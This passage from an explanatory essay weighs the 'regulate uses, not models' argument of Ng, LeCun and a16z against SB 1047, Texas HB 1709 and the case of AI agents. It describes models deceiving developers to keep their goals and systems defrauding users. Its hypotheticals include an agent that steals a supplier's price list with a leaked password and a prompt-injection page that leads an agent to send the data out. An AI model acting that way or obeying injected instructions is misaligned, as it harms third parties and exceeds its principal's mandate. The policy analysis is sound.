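# "Regulate uses, not models" and AI agents that choose their own actions

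## What does "regulate uses, not models" say, and who argues for it?

"Regulate uses, not models" is the position that the law should forbid or control harmful applications of artificial intelligence (AI), such as fraud, discriminatory lending and unsafe medical devices, and leave alone the general-purpose systems they run on. Its best-known advocates are Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and investor who founded the teaching company DeepLearning.AI; Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who spent years as Meta's chief AI scientist; and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). They pressed the position hardest in 2023 and 2024, against a White House executive order and a Californian bill, SB 1047, both of which singled out AI models by their size.

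### Terms and an example

A model is a trained AI network. An application is a product or service that uses a model for a particular purpose, such as medical diagnosis. An agent is a system that uses a model to plan and take actions with tools, such as a web browser or a company's email account, with little human direction at each step. The developer trains the model, the deployer puts a system into operation, and the user gives it tasks. One company can be all three. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a working paper from the legal research institute LawAI, treats model developers, application deployers and end users as separate points where a legislature can intervene.

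Suppose a man asks a chatbot to write emails that seem to come from a bank, sends them to a few thousand pensioners and empties the accounts of those who answer. The neural network that wrote the emails is the model, and the chatbot is the application. The company that trained the network is the developer, the company that runs the chatbot is the deployer, and the man is the user. He has committed fraud, and a prosecutor can charge him without a law specific to AI.

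Lawyers call the fact that brings a person, product or company under a rule the rule's trigger. Use-based regulation applies because of what somebody does with AI. Fraud law is an example when a fraudster uses a chatbot, because its trigger is the deception. Model-based regulation applies because of a property of the model, most often the computing power used to train it. Entity-based regulation applies because of a property of the company that develops the model, such as how much it spends on AI research.

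When a rule applies is separate from what triggers it. Fraud law imposes penalties and damages after the harm. Other rules impose duties before anything has gone wrong, such as requiring the developer to test how readily the model will impersonate a bank. Use-based rules can also apply before any harm, though people often confuse the two distinctions and assume they can't. Medical device approval, for example, is triggered by the device's medical purpose and happens before the device reaches patients. A rule that falls on the model's developer can likewise apply after the fact, as when a statute makes the developer pay whenever somebody commits a large enough crime with its model.

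The fraudster in the example chose the fraud, and the advocates had such a person in mind when they first set out their position. An AI agent, however, can choose a harmful act itself. If a shopkeeper tells an agent to collect unpaid bills and it sends the debtors forged court summonses, the forgery is an unrequested act, meaning a harmful act that the agent chose and that no person asked it to do. This can happen even with an agent that is not on the market, because developers also run systems inside the company, including in tests, without releasing them to customers, a practice known as internal deployment.

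### The electric motor

Ng gives the fullest statement of the case in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, written in 2023 for the U.S. Senate's AI Insight Forum. He writes that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity and the internet. It has so many uses that it is hard to say what it is good for, and some people will put it to bad uses. He illustrates this with Nikola Tesla's alternating-current motor, which is a technology, while a blender or an electric car built with it is an application. A regulator cannot say much about the dangers of the motor alone, but the dangers of a blender are easy to list, and a manufacturer can design against them. Ng applies the same distinction to AI and counts a system as technology if a company is still testing it in its datacenter and it has no end users.

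The executive order Ng had in mind used the amount of computation behind a model to gauge its risk. He compares this with regulating motors by horsepower. He grants that a 100-horsepower motor, enough for an electric car, can do more damage than a 2-horsepower motor, enough for a powerful blender. But either could go into a dangerous medical device, drive machinery in a bioweapons laboratory or power an armed drone. He concludes that it makes sense to regulate medical devices, biological products and weapons, but not motors. Likewise, a small model and a large one can both give bad medical advice, produce disinformation or control a weapon. The comparison shows that size is a poor way to separate dangerous cases from harmless ones, though Ng's concession about the car motor suggests that size carries some information about risk.

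Ng proposes regulating applications according to what they do and how many people they reach, rather than by model size. Medical devices carry a risk of death, while chat systems carry a risk of misinformation. A social media company with 100 million users can spread far more disinformation than a message board with 100, and a chatbot that talks to 100 million people poses more risk than a research project that tries its system on 100. He cites as precedent the federal agency OSHA, which sets stricter workplace safety requirements for large employers than for small ones. Rules of this kind would tighten as an application spreads, so they would reach companies at about the time they can afford to comply and would not hold up a startup with 100 users.

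Ng supports a good deal of regulation. He wants laws to make medical devices and self-driving cars safe and to stop underwriting software from discriminating on protected characteristics. He also wants mandatory transparency from the largest platforms. He argues that the public learned about many of the harms of social media through whistleblowers, journalists, academic studies and luck, and that even at YouTube most employees did not know how a recommendation engine tuned for engagement was amplifying hateful content. He would extend PATA, a proposed transparency law for social media, to any company that delivers content to a large audience, whether or not harm had been proven. He would also fund agencies such as the standards institute NIST to estimate how likely particular AI disasters are.

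In an August 2024 article for Time, Ng criticized a specific bill, SB 1047, which would have made developers liable for certain harms that other people caused with their models. He called it a grave mistake. His earlier comparison to a motor's horsepower was about measurement, but this time he used the motor to make a point about control. A motor can end up in a blender, an electric vehicle, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and its maker can't guarantee that no customer will ever build the bomb. Similarly, a computer manufacturer can't guarantee that no criminal will use its product to hack a bank, and a pencil manufacturer can't guarantee that nobody will use its pencils to write illegal speech. Ng argued that holding makers liable for such uses demands something they can't deliver.

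In a newsletter of the same year, *Blenders Versus Bombs*, Ng (2024) argues that motor makers under such a law would shut down or make motors too small for most purposes, and the public would lose its dialysis machines along with the bombs. He adds that safety is a property of applications, not models, an idea he credits to the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. He also offers some evidence about AI itself. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and Ng knew of no defence against someone downloading such a model and retraining it to remove its safety training. Closed models are vulnerable to "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to answer what its developer trained it to refuse. This evidence supports his claim about control better than any analogy does, because it concerns AI models, which he wants to leave unregulated.

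In Time, he praises two measures that regulate applications. One is the Defiance Act, a bill against non-consensual deepfake pornography that the U.S. Senate had just passed unanimously. The other is Federal Trade Commission guidance against fake product reviews. In the newsletter he goes further and says governments may ban whole classes of application, such as certain munitions.

### Open research and the cost of liability

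The slogan predates the dispute over model size. In *Facebook AI guru says regulate its use, not the tech* (Oman Observer, 2021), LeCun told the news agency AFP that he generally favours regulating a particular application rather than a technology. His example was face recognition, which can help people without papers prove who they are, and so open a bank account or draw social benefits, but can also identify passers-by in the street. He wanted the first use to stay legal and called for very strict privacy rules against the second. He worried that European proposals, though well meant, might hinder research by slowing down the people on whom innovation depends. Towards the end of the interview, he looked forward to robots that people could give a task without explaining how to do it. This comes close to describing an agent, but he did not connect such machines to his rule about applications.

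In *Testimony of Yann LeCun*, given to the Senate's intelligence committee, LeCun (2023) ranked AI with the microprocessor, the personal computer and the internet, and expected people to use it for good and bad ends, as they had used every earlier technology. One section defends open sharing, partly by arguing that outside researchers who can test a model will find its weaknesses. The slogan does not appear there. LeCun, who spoke for Meta, welcomed work with regulators on transparency requirements and on standards for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to expose its faults. A developer could meet such standards before anyone had chosen a use for the model, so the testimony is much milder than the position people associate with him.

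LeCun was blunter in October 2023. "Regulating research and development in AI is incredibly counterproductive," he told the Financial Times, in an interview that Today in the Markets reproduces. He accused some of Meta's competitors of seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that dominant firms shape to keep rivals out. He also pointed out to the journalist Steven Levy, according to TechRadar's *AI is not the problem but regulation might be a big one*, that a company using AI in an industry such as pharmaceuticals must already obey that industry's rules. At the VivaTech fair, he compared language models to the printing press, which the Catholic Church and the Ottoman Empire had tried to resist. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that he also accused companies like Anthropic there of in effect lobbying to make open source illegal. His argument is mainly about who could still do research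 if governments licensed or restricted it, and less about where harm comes from.

Jeremy Howard, a founder of the AI research company Answer.AI, combined the two lines of thought in a statement quoted by Willison (2024). Howard wrote that the creator of a model can't ensure that nobody ever uses it to do harm, any more than the developer of a web browser, calculator or word processor could. This is also Ng's point about the motor. Howard added that if the makers of such tools were liable, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams would go on building them. He wanted to regulate AI in high-risk areas instead, such as healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure.

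### Hammers, protocols and marginal risk

Matt Perault, a16z's head of AI policy, turned these arguments into a programme for legislators. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, Perault (2025) starts with legal history. No single law governs how companies build computers, but a person who commits a crime with one is liable for the crime. Similarly, a person who hurts somebody with a hammer is liable for the injury, and lawmakers have never created a separate regime for making hammers. His closest precedent is the internet. Congress supported its development with a 1992 statute and put no burdens on TCP/IP, the protocol that connects computers. The protocols behind websites (HTTP) and email (SMTP) were also unregulated. The law dealt with browsers, websites and the people who used them.

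Perault's second claim is that most of the necessary law already exists. Statutes against fraud, deceptive trade practices, civil rights violations and anti-competitive conduct contain no exception for AI. The government may lack the capacity to enforce them, so he suggests technical training for prosecutors and better coordination between agencies. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, makes a similar argument in a16z's *AI Doesn't Need New Rules Yet*. Perault argues that rules on development would not change a fraudster's liability but would raise costs for what a16z calls "Little Tech", the startups that compete with the largest companies but can't assign dozens of lawyers to compliance as those companies can.

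Cars and aircraft are obvious exceptions to the historical claim, and Perault raised them with his colleague Martin Casado in the a16z podcast episode *How Should AI Be Regulated?* (January 2026). Casado, a general partner who invests in AI infrastructure, replied that governments do add rules when somebody puts a computer into an airplane. Those rules depend on where the computer is installed. He said a legislator has to understand the specific new risk before adding rules beyond those.

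That reply rests on the idea of marginal risk, which Casado (2024) defines in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* as a new class of risk, introduced by a new technology, that requires a fundamental shift in policy. The internet created such risks, including worms, which spread from machine to machine by themselves, and an asymmetry in which countries became more vulnerable the more they relied on computers. Governments changed their policies in response. In December 2024, Casado argued that nobody had yet shown what marginal risk AI posed over existing computer systems, and that lawmakers should keep the rules they had until somebody did. He recalled that many people had called OpenAI's early model GPT-2 too dangerous to release, and that far stronger models had since been in production for years with little effect on the threat landscape.

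Marginal risk is a rule that puts the burden of proof on those who want to regulate development and specifies what they would need to show. It leaves open how much evidence would be enough and who would have the duty to look for it.

In January 2026, Casado also argued that a law on AI development would have to define AI, which has no single definition, and that every past attempt at one now looks silly. On this view, the law should instead cover harmful uses, which lawmakers can describe with some precision. The notes to *How Should AI Be Regulated?* summarize the argument by saying that rules on development are hard to define, easy to evade and soon out of date. In the same conversation, Jai Ramaswamy, the firm's chief legal officer and a former prosecutor, drew a parallel with malware. In the United States, it is a crime to send out malware to compromise other people's computers, but not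 simply to write it, since security testers write much the same code to find holes in their clients' systems.

Numerical thresholds have a related problem. A company can avoid a threshold based on training cost by outsourcing part of the training, according to a16z's *What Counts as an AI Startup*. In the same piece, Perault says he would prefer thresholds based on a company's impact and market presence. This is close to Ng's proposal that rules should become stricter as reach grows.

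### How a16z has qualified the slogan

In a16z's *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*, a podcast from about autumn 2025, Perault complained that people hear "regulate use, do not regulate development" as "do not regulate". He said existing law is a good place to start and "probably not where we end". When the host asked whether a breakthrough in the next few years might make rules on use insufficient, Perault called that conceivable and referred to Casado's test of marginal risk.

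The host's question raises the objection that a use-based regime applies only after harm has occurred. Perault answered that the legal system is designed to work this way. He asked listeners to imagine a government that collects information on a citizen, estimates how likely he is to break the law and acts against him in advance. Most people would find this invasive, and it would often fail. His comparison is to policing people. It leaves out product safety, where duties that apply before any injury are routine and where Ng, for one, wants them.

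Perault had faced a harder version of the complaint a few months earlier, in The Cognitive Revolution's *a16z on Protecting Little Tech*. The interviewer, Nathan Labenz, raised the case of a virus that escapes from a laboratory, where nobody deployed it or meant to and the harm is irreversible. Perault replied that society gives researchers wide latitude because dangerous research also yields cures, and that the law should penalise the release. He said AI development is "just science. It's math." But he accepted that existing law might need tweaks where it fails to account for harms from the use of AI.

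The largest qualifications stand in a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, which the firm published before the January 2026 podcast. Its first pillar is the familiar one, that Congress should punish harmful uses. (The firm pairs this with views on who should be liable, and would let defendants point to good-faith safeguards.) Some of the other eight pillars go well beyond the slogan:

- A technical federal office could identify, test and benchmark what models can do in areas that bear on national security. The roadmap names chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks and also "the ability to evade human control".
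- Developers of base models would have to disclose who built the model and when, what period its training data covers, what it is for, which languages it supports and on what terms people may use it. Less powerful models would be exempt.
- Providers that know a user is a minor would owe duties before any harm, among them parental controls and a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts.
- Congress would take the lead in regulating model development, while the states police harmful uses within their borders.

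The disclosure duty is model-based regulation by any ordinary reading, since it applies to base models and exempts the less powerful ones. It is also light, because a developer could satisfy it with a page of text and a16z does not propose delaying a release over a bad test result. The division of labour between Congress and the states, which a16z defends again in *Who Regulates AI*, shows that part of the firm's objection is about which government may regulate models. Without that division, a single state such as California could set terms for the whole industry.

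Casado added an exception of his own in the January episode. He said that if a developer could build something that "you couldn't contain", and somebody showed that this was a risk today's computer systems do not pose, that would be entirely new and a conversation about regulating development could begin. Ramaswamy agreed that people who knew they were building Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, would be having a different discussion. Both were confident that nobody was in that situation. As of January 2026, then, a16z's objection to rules on development was conditional on the evidence, and Casado had roughly described the evidence that would change his mind.

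### Commercial interests

Most of the people who make this argument stand to gain if legislators accept it, and some of them say so. The author's note under Ng's Time article lists him as managing general partner of AI Fund, executive chairman of LandingAI and chairman of the online education company Coursera, in addition to his post at Stanford. LeCun worked for Meta when he testified and when the Financial Times interviewed him. Meta was then releasing its models openly and had reason to dislike rules that would make this risky. LeCun testified that his work at Meta did not involve developing products or policies.

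As an investor, a16z has the largest and most varied stake. The firm says a long horizon keeps it honest, because its funds run for 10 to 20 years and a boom in unsafe products followed by a crash would hurt both the firm and its investors. Collin McCune, its head of government affairs, admits in a16z's podcast that he sounds as if he is "pitching my book" when he tells lawmakers that the firm's interests match the country's. The firm's stake has grown since then. In August 2026 it launched a 1.1 billion dollar fund for AI hardware, from chips to data centres and robots, as StartupCafe's *Nou fond de investiții de 1,1 miliarde dolari, pentru antreprenori AI* reports.

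It also spends heavily on politics. Spider's Web's *Nie rządzi żadną firmą, słucha się go Trump* (2026), a Polish profile of Marc Andreessen, cites a New York Times count showing that the firm and its two founders have given more than $115 million in the current election cycle, more than any other openly declared donor. The profile also cites a Bloomberg report that White House officials call a16z before acting on AI, and that one former official says its chief lobbyist effectively has a veto. The White House denies this.

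Critics doubt the firm's description of itself as the voice of small companies. Masnick (2026), in *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, points out that Andreessen has sat on Meta's board for years. Tyler Johnston (2026) of the watchdog group The Midas Project, in *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*, describes the firm's investments in a network of fake social media accounts, companion apps that he links to suicide, and a platform that hosts thousands of deepfake models, nearly all of which target identifiable women. These are applications, so legislators who took regulating uses seriously would start with companies like these, and a16z would lose money. The firm therefore has a clear financial motive to oppose rules on models, but a mixed one on rules for uses. How hard it pushes for rules on uses is a fair test of its sincerity, but the merit of the argument doesn't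 depend on who makes it.

The advocates, in turn, accuse their opponents of self-interest. Ng writes that large companies exaggerate the dangers of AI so that regulation will "pull up the ladder" behind them, and that non-profit groups raise money on fears they have conjured up.

### The argument in five premises

None of these authors sets out the case step by step, and they do not all rely on the same parts of it. The version below is the strongest that can be reconstructed from their statements.

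1. **Generality.** A model does no particular harm until somebody puts it to a purpose. This is Ng's motor before it goes into the blender or the bomb.
2. **Choice.** An identifiable person or firm other than the model's maker picks that purpose, as the attacker with the hammer does.
3. **Deterrence.** Law can find the one who chose and can deter others from choosing the same. Perault's confidence in existing statutes and better-equipped prosecutors depends on this.
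4. **Foresight.** The maker can neither foresee the choice nor prevent it. Ng's pencil manufacturer and Howard's word processor belong here, and so does the evidence on retraining and jailbreaks.
5. **Cost.** Rules on building models burden startups, research and open-weight models more than they prevent harm. LeCun, Howard and a16z put most of their weight on this premise.

These five premises imply that legislators should attach duties and penalties to harmful uses and leave model development unregulated. The first three support regulating uses, and the last two support leaving models alone. A reader who accepts the first three but doubts the fifth could consistently want to regulate both uses and models. Casado's concept of marginal risk determines who has to produce evidence when somebody disputes one of the five, and is not itself a premise.

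The deterrence premise depends on the choice premise, because a penalty works on whoever made the decision, and if nobody made it there is nobody to deter. The foresight premise also draws on choice, since the motor maker is excused partly because another person independently decided to build the bomb. The cost premise is an empirical claim about how compliance affects companies and how much harm it prevents, so it could be true no matter who chooses the purpose.

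The advocates argue at length for their claims about generality, foresight and cost, but they mostly take for granted that a person or company chooses how the technology is used. In their examples, a criminal uses AI, a company deploys a tool, or someone puts a motor to work. The main exception is a passage in Ng's Senate statement, where he imagines a leading AI system that picks a harmful goal by itself. In a calculation he calls hypothetical, he puts the chance that this happens and ends in human extinction within a century at one in ten million.

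## Which objections did the argument face before agents acted on their own?

In 2024 and 2025, most people knew AI as a chatbot that answered a prompt and then waited for the next one. A person decided what to ask and what to do with the answer. The best evidence for "regulate uses, not models" at the time was that the rules its advocates opposed measured models in a way that soon stopped working.

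### Computing power as a measure of risk

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models whose training used more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic) and cost more than $100 million. No research had shown that models become dangerous at that threshold. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball, a policy writer who later joined the White House science office, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a legal scholar, explain that supporters meant the 10^26 figure as a rough stand-in for the generation of models after GPT-4. They accept proxies in general, which the law uses all the time, but object that this one no longer tracks what it stood for.

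Their main example appeared on 12 September 2024, before Newsom had signed or vetoed the bill, when OpenAI released o1-mini, a smaller version of its o1 model. OpenAI had trained both models to reason at length before replying, using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever led to good answers. On AIME, a mathematics competition for American high school students, OpenAI (2024) reported 70.0% for o1-mini, against 44.6% for o1-preview, an early version of the larger model, and 74.4% for o1 itself. On the programming contest site Codeforces, o1-mini reached a rating of 1650, against 1258 for o1-preview and 1673 for o1. It was 80% cheaper to use than o1-preview. Willison recorded a remark by Jason Wei, a researcher at OpenAI, who called such a mathematics score from a small model "so good that it's hard to believe".

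OpenAI did not disclose how much computation it used to train o1-mini, so the claim that the model would have escaped SB 1047 depends on an estimate of its size. A paper from Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, gave a figure of about 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that this figure may be wrong and that Microsoft may have published it by accident. A common rule of thumb is that a model's initial training takes about six operations per parameter for every token (a word or part of a word) of training text. At 100 billion parameters, reaching the threshold of 10^26 operations would require roughly 170 trillion tokens. Meta reported using about 15 trillion for Llama 3, a leading open-weight model of the same year. Industry observers estimate that later stages of training account for only 10 to 20 percent of the total computation. This strongly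 supports Ball and Ramakrishnan's claim that o1-mini almost certainly fell below the threshold, even if its true size was two or three times the estimate.

The o1 models also improve when they think for longer, which uses more computing power for each answer. A threshold on training doesn't count that extra computing power. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, gives the example of a capability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers at once, but perhaps only 10^24 in one that can sample many answers or reason at length. Ansari compares the European Union's AI Act, the American executive order (since revoked) and Britain's emerging rules, and finds that none of them imposes duties based on the computing power used to run a model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, also uses the computation spent on initial training as its example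 of a proxy that can go wrong.

Even training computation is hard to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count the computation that produced artificial training data, or a training run that crashed and had to start again. They also ask what happens if a model above the threshold designs a more efficient successor that falls below it. Hundreds of small models working in parallel might do as much damage as one large model, though none of them would be covered. States could answer these questions differently, and developers would have a reason to count their computation in ways that keep them just under the threshold.

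All this supports Ng's comparison with regulating motors by horsepower, but it gives less support to his conclusion that the law should leave models alone. Size still indicates something about a model's abilities, since the small o1-mini knew little outside science and mathematics. OpenAI rated its knowledge of dates and biographies as comparable to that of GPT-4o mini, another small model. Ansari would keep thresholds as a first screen. A legislature could also look for a better trigger, such as a dangerous property of the model itself. Ball and Ramakrishnan advise against this for now, partly because researchers disagree about how to measure such properties. Developers would also have a reason not to look for a dangerous property if finding one brought them under the law. Ball and Ramakrishnan instead propose regulating large developers as companies. The o1-mini example is a reason to drop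 the 10^26 threshold, but it doesn't settle whether developers should have duties.

### Flaws that a user cannot see

Ball and Ramakrishnan are as critical of use-based rules as of thresholds. They first object that some dangerous properties arise during training, before a model has any users. Their main concern is a model that tends to deceive people. A company that builds a customer service tool on such a model receives it already trained, as billions of numbers, and generally can't find the tendency in them, let alone remove it. A rule addressed to users makes the least sense when the user is the victim, as when a system blackmails or defrauds the person it works for.

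Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that the evidence for such tendencies was thin in 2025. They cite early experiments in which a model seemed to deceive its developer to keep its original goals through training, but note that researchers dispute how well these experiments predict behaviour outside the laboratory. They do not claim that AI systems at the time were deceiving people in this way. They also partly agree with Ng that safety is a property of applications, because they think it often depends on the systems and procedures around a model.

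A defender of use-based rules could reply that a deployer can detect a flaw without understanding it. A bank can test whether its loan software discriminates without knowing how the software works. If the bank is liable for the result, it will demand guarantees from the developer or find another supplier, so the developer still faces pressure to fix the flaw. This reply works well for flaws that show up in ordinary testing but poorly for deception, since a model that behaves well in tests and badly afterwards will pass the bank's tests too. But while people still read a chatbot's answers before acting on them, a hidden flaw usually did damage only if someone acted on a bad answer, so the objection was mainly a warning about later systems.

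### Predicting the uses of a general tool

The second objection is that legislators who want to control uses before any harm occurs have to know what those uses will be. Ng excuses the motor maker because it can't foresee what its customers will build, but a legislature can't foresee this any better. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that most legislators are generalists with little time for AI, and that AI may open up new kinds of scientific, commercial and military activity. They add that a rule about the proper way to use a technology preserves the assumptions of the time it was written, and may forbid a better way that nobody had thought of.

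Perault's reliance on existing law partly answers the objection, because a fraud statute doesn't need to list the tools a fraudster might use. The objection therefore does little to weaken the case for penalties after the fact for broad kinds of wrondoing. It is more serious for duties imposed beforehand, because legislators must specify in advance which uses those duties cover. This is manageable for medical devices, Ng's favourite case, because their purpose is narrow and regulators have long experience with them. It becomes difficult when a legislature tries to write such duties for many fields at once.

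### The job advertisement and Texas House Bill 1709

Ball and Ramakrishnan's third objection is that rules on use can burden far more people than rules on models, and they support it with Texas's attempt to regulate use. Republican state representative Giovanni Capriglione introduced House Bill 1709, the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, at the end of 2024. The bill mainly targeted algorithmic discrimination, in which software treats people worse because of their race, age, sex or another protected characteristic. *The EU AI Act is Coming to America* (Ball, 2025) describes a real case in which hospitals used a program that recommended less care for black patients because it had learned from records in which hospitals had spent less on them.

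SB 1047 would have applied to a handful of companies with very expensive models. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Texas Plows Ahead* (2025), the Texas bill covered developers, distributors and corporate users of AI models, whatever the models' size or cost. Ball counted similar bills in a dozen states, including Texas.

A company had duties under HB 1709 if an AI system was a "substantial factor" in a "consequential decision". A decision was consequential if it materially affected a consumer's access to, or terms for, things like housing, insurance, health care or an employment opportunity. A factor was substantial if it was considered in the decision, was likely to change the outcome, and weighed more than any other factor. A company that deployed such a system had to write an impact assessment every year, and again within 90 days of any substantial modification.

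Suppose a supermarket chain advertises a cashier's job on a social network. (Ball and Ramakrishnan's example is a small business, but the bill exempted small businesses.) The network's software picks which users see the advertisement. Somebody who never sees it is unlikely to apply, so this choice arguably affects access to an employment opportunity and counts as a consequential decision. The software makes the choice alone, so no other factor outweighs it. On this reading, the supermarket needs an impact assessment because it posted an advertisement. The assessment would have to describe the software's purpose, data and performance, whether it might discriminate, and who monitors it. The bill asked only for what the supermarket could reasonably know, but that would be little, because the software belongs to another company.

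Under the bill's text, the supermarket might not have needed the paperwork, for several reasons. If the relevant decision is whom to hire, the network's software does not outweigh the application and the interview. The bill defined deploying a system as putting it into effect or commercialising it, which describes the social network better than the supermarket. Its definition of a consumer also left out anyone acting in an "employment context", and a court would have had to decide whether that excluded job seekers. When Ball first used the example, in February 2025, he wrote that "we have very little idea" whether the business would need the paperwork. By July, he and Ramakrishnan thought it plausibly would, which is about the strongest claim the text supports.

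A supermarket's lawyers would still have had to advise the company before any court had ruled, and that uncertainty costs money. Colorado had passed a similar law in May 2024, and after months of review a state task force reported "firm disagreement" over what "substantial factor" should mean. For the overall cost, Ball uses a European estimate that the EU's AI Act would normally add 5 to 15 percent to what companies spend on AI. That estimate is only a rough guide because it concerns a different law and was made before ChatGPT.

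*Texas Moves to Regulate AI*, an article from Ng's company DeepLearning.AI, approved of the bill's attempt to restrict harmful applications rather than the underlying technology, but criticised its compliance burden, broad wording, weak protection for open source and failure to separate research from commercial use. Advocates of regulating uses can fairly say that a badly written law does not discredit the general approach.

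Texas gave them some support. According to the law firm Duane Morris (2026), businesses objected and the first bill never left committee. The legislature passed a narrower one, HB 149, which took effect in January 2026. K&L Gates' *Pared Back Version of the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025) reports that employers no longer have to write impact assessments and that the law prohibits particular uses. For example, it bans systems intended to encourage self-harm or crime, and it bars government bodies from "social scoring" citizens.

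Texas narrowed the law largely by tying it to intent. Ferraro and Saber (2025) describe its prohibitions as covering only a few intentional harms in *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation*, and K&L Gates notes that an unequal effect on different groups does not prove an intent to discriminate. A program like the one in Ball's hospital case could well fall outside such a law, because nobody meant it to give black patients less care. The new law costs far less to comply with than HB 1709, but it depends much more on finding a person who meant to do harm.

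### Does the law leave tools alone?

The advocates also appeal to history, citing Perault's hammers and computers and Ng's electric motors as general-purpose tools that the law leaves alone. Taken literally, that claim is wrong. The U.S. Department of Energy sets minimum efficiency standards for many electric motors, and the required efficiency depends partly on horsepower, the measure Ng chose to show how misguided such rules would be. The Federal Communications Commission limits computers' radio-frequency emissions, which can interfere with radio and television reception. Manufacturers have to meet these rules before anyone has decided how the motor or computer will be used.

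Neither example weakens the analogy much. An inefficient motor wastes electricity in a blender or a dialysis machine, and a badly shielded computer interferes with the neighbour's radio whatever its owner is typing. Regulators can address these harms at the factory because they depend little on how the product is later used. Ng and Perault mean harms that depend on what somebody does with the tool, and an efficiency standard doesn't stop anyone from putting a motor in a bomb. The examples do narrow the historical claim, because they show that the law regulates a tool when the harm comes from the tool itself. If Ball and Ramakrishnan are right that training can make a model tend to deceive its users, the motor and the computer are precedents for a rule on developers.

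Toolmakers also face liability for defective products. If the head flies off a badly made hammer, the injured person can sue the manufacturer. Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, note that American tort law already requires AI developers to take reasonable care that their products do not harm others. In their view, SB 1047 as amended would mostly have clarified that duty. This weakens the comparison with the hammer, but it doesn't answer Ng's complaint that no developer can guarantee what strangers will do with its model. Reasonable care is a weaker requirement than a guarantee, and the two sides disagreed about which the bill would have imposed.

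Dual-use materials are a much bigger problem for the analogy. The AI critic Gary Marcus, in *The misguided backlash against California’s SB-1047*, answered Ng with the example of explosives. Both quarries and bombers use them, so the law regulates how companies make and distribute explosives, whom they sell them to and what they must report, before anyone misuses them. In the United States, a business needs a federal licence to manufacture them. Governments also control enriched uranium, which can fuel a power station or a bomb. These rules apply to the maker and the seller because of what a buyer might do, and Ng's motor analogy was supposed to show that such rules make no sense.

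Ng could reply that he never opposed regulating explosives, since he wants governments to regulate weapons. Explosives have a few well-known uses and a danger that nobody disputes, while a language model has countless uses, most of them harmless. Casado's test of marginal risk also supports treating the two differently, since the danger of explosives has been plain for centuries and he saw no comparable demonstration for AI in 2024. The two also differ in practice, because a regulator can follow a crate of dynamite from the factory to the quarry, but once a developer has published an open-weight model, anyone can copy it for almost nothing.

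These replies are reasonable and were probably sufficient for the chatbots of 2024. They also give up the general rule, because they accept that the law may control a sufficiently dangerous product before anyone misuses it. The internet protocols remain a good precedent for Perault, since none of these counterexamples involves them. But whether a particular model is more like TCP/IP or dynamite depends on what it can do, and somebody has to test the model to find that out.

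## Which premises fail when an agent chooses the harmful act?

Both sides in the dispute over SB 1047 mostly pictured a person who decides what a model is for. Ng complained in TIME's *The Problem With California's AI Bill* (2024) that a provider cannot "determine how someone will use their technology downstream". That is plausible when a person chooses the use, but an agent that picks its own means can do harm even if nobody put it to a harmful use. A small example can show how this affects the argument by keeping the harm the same and changing the person behind it.

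The owner of a small kitchen-fitting firm needs a supplier's trade prices for worktops by Friday to quote for a job, but the supplier shows them only to registered customers who log in. The firm has an agent with a web browser and access to the company's email. The agent logs in with another customer's password and copies the whole price list, which the firm has no right to. A clerk who did this would probably be committing a crime. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) expect agents to become increasingly capable of such acts.

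### Five versions of the same theft

In case A, the owner found the password in a leaked list and told the agent to use it. She chose the theft, and all five premises hold. The model did nothing harmful until she gave it this purpose. She is an identifiable person other than the developer, the supplier's login records may lead a prosecutor to her, and fear of prosecution might have deterred her. The developer has never heard of the supplier and could at most have trained the model to refuse, which a determined user can often get around. a16z's *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime* calls rules on development a "bank shot", meaning an indirect approach, and argues that it is more direct to forbid fraud and prosecute the people who commit it. This seems right for case A. The model's abilities may have let the owner do something she lacked the skill to do alone, but she still made the choice.

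In case B, she types only "get me the supplier's trade prices by Friday" and goes home. The agent checks the supplier's public website, emails the sales office and gets no answer. It then looks for another way in and finds the leaked password. The theft is an unrequested act because the owner chose only the goal and the deadline, both lawful, and the agent chose the means.

The choice premise fails because it requires a person who picked the harmful purpose, and nobody did. The deterrence premise is weaker too, because the threat of prosecution for theft can't change a decision the owner never made, though it might have made her more careful. The generality premise still holds, since the model did no harm until she gave it a task and a browser. But it helps a regulator less here, because no list of harmful uses would include collecting a supplier's prices.

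The foresight premise is also weakened, though less obviously. Ng's evidence on retraining and jailbreaks concerns people who are trying to defeat the safeguards, which the kitchen fitter is not doing. In his Senate statement, Ng cites Narayanan and Kapoor for the view that AI is already very good at avoiding accidental harms, as opposed to harms that a malicious expert directs. If they are right, developers have considerable control over the kind of act in case B, and the pencil manufacturer's excuse does not suit them well. Although the developer could not have predicted this supplier or this password, it could have predicted that an agent with a deadline will sometimes look for a way round a login page, and it could have tested for that. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, a LawAI article on American negligence law, argues that a novel or obscure path to the harm should not by itself excuse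 a developer.

Case C adds an outsider. While looking for prices, the agent opens a web page where a fraudster has hidden instructions for visiting agents. The instructions supply the password and an address to which the agent should send the price list, and the agent complies. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The choice premise holds because the fraudster chose the theft, although he is not the user. A law that applied only to the user would reach a kitchen fitter who didn't know about the theft. Deterrence works about as well on the fraudster as on any other hacker, which is poorly if he is anonymous and abroad.

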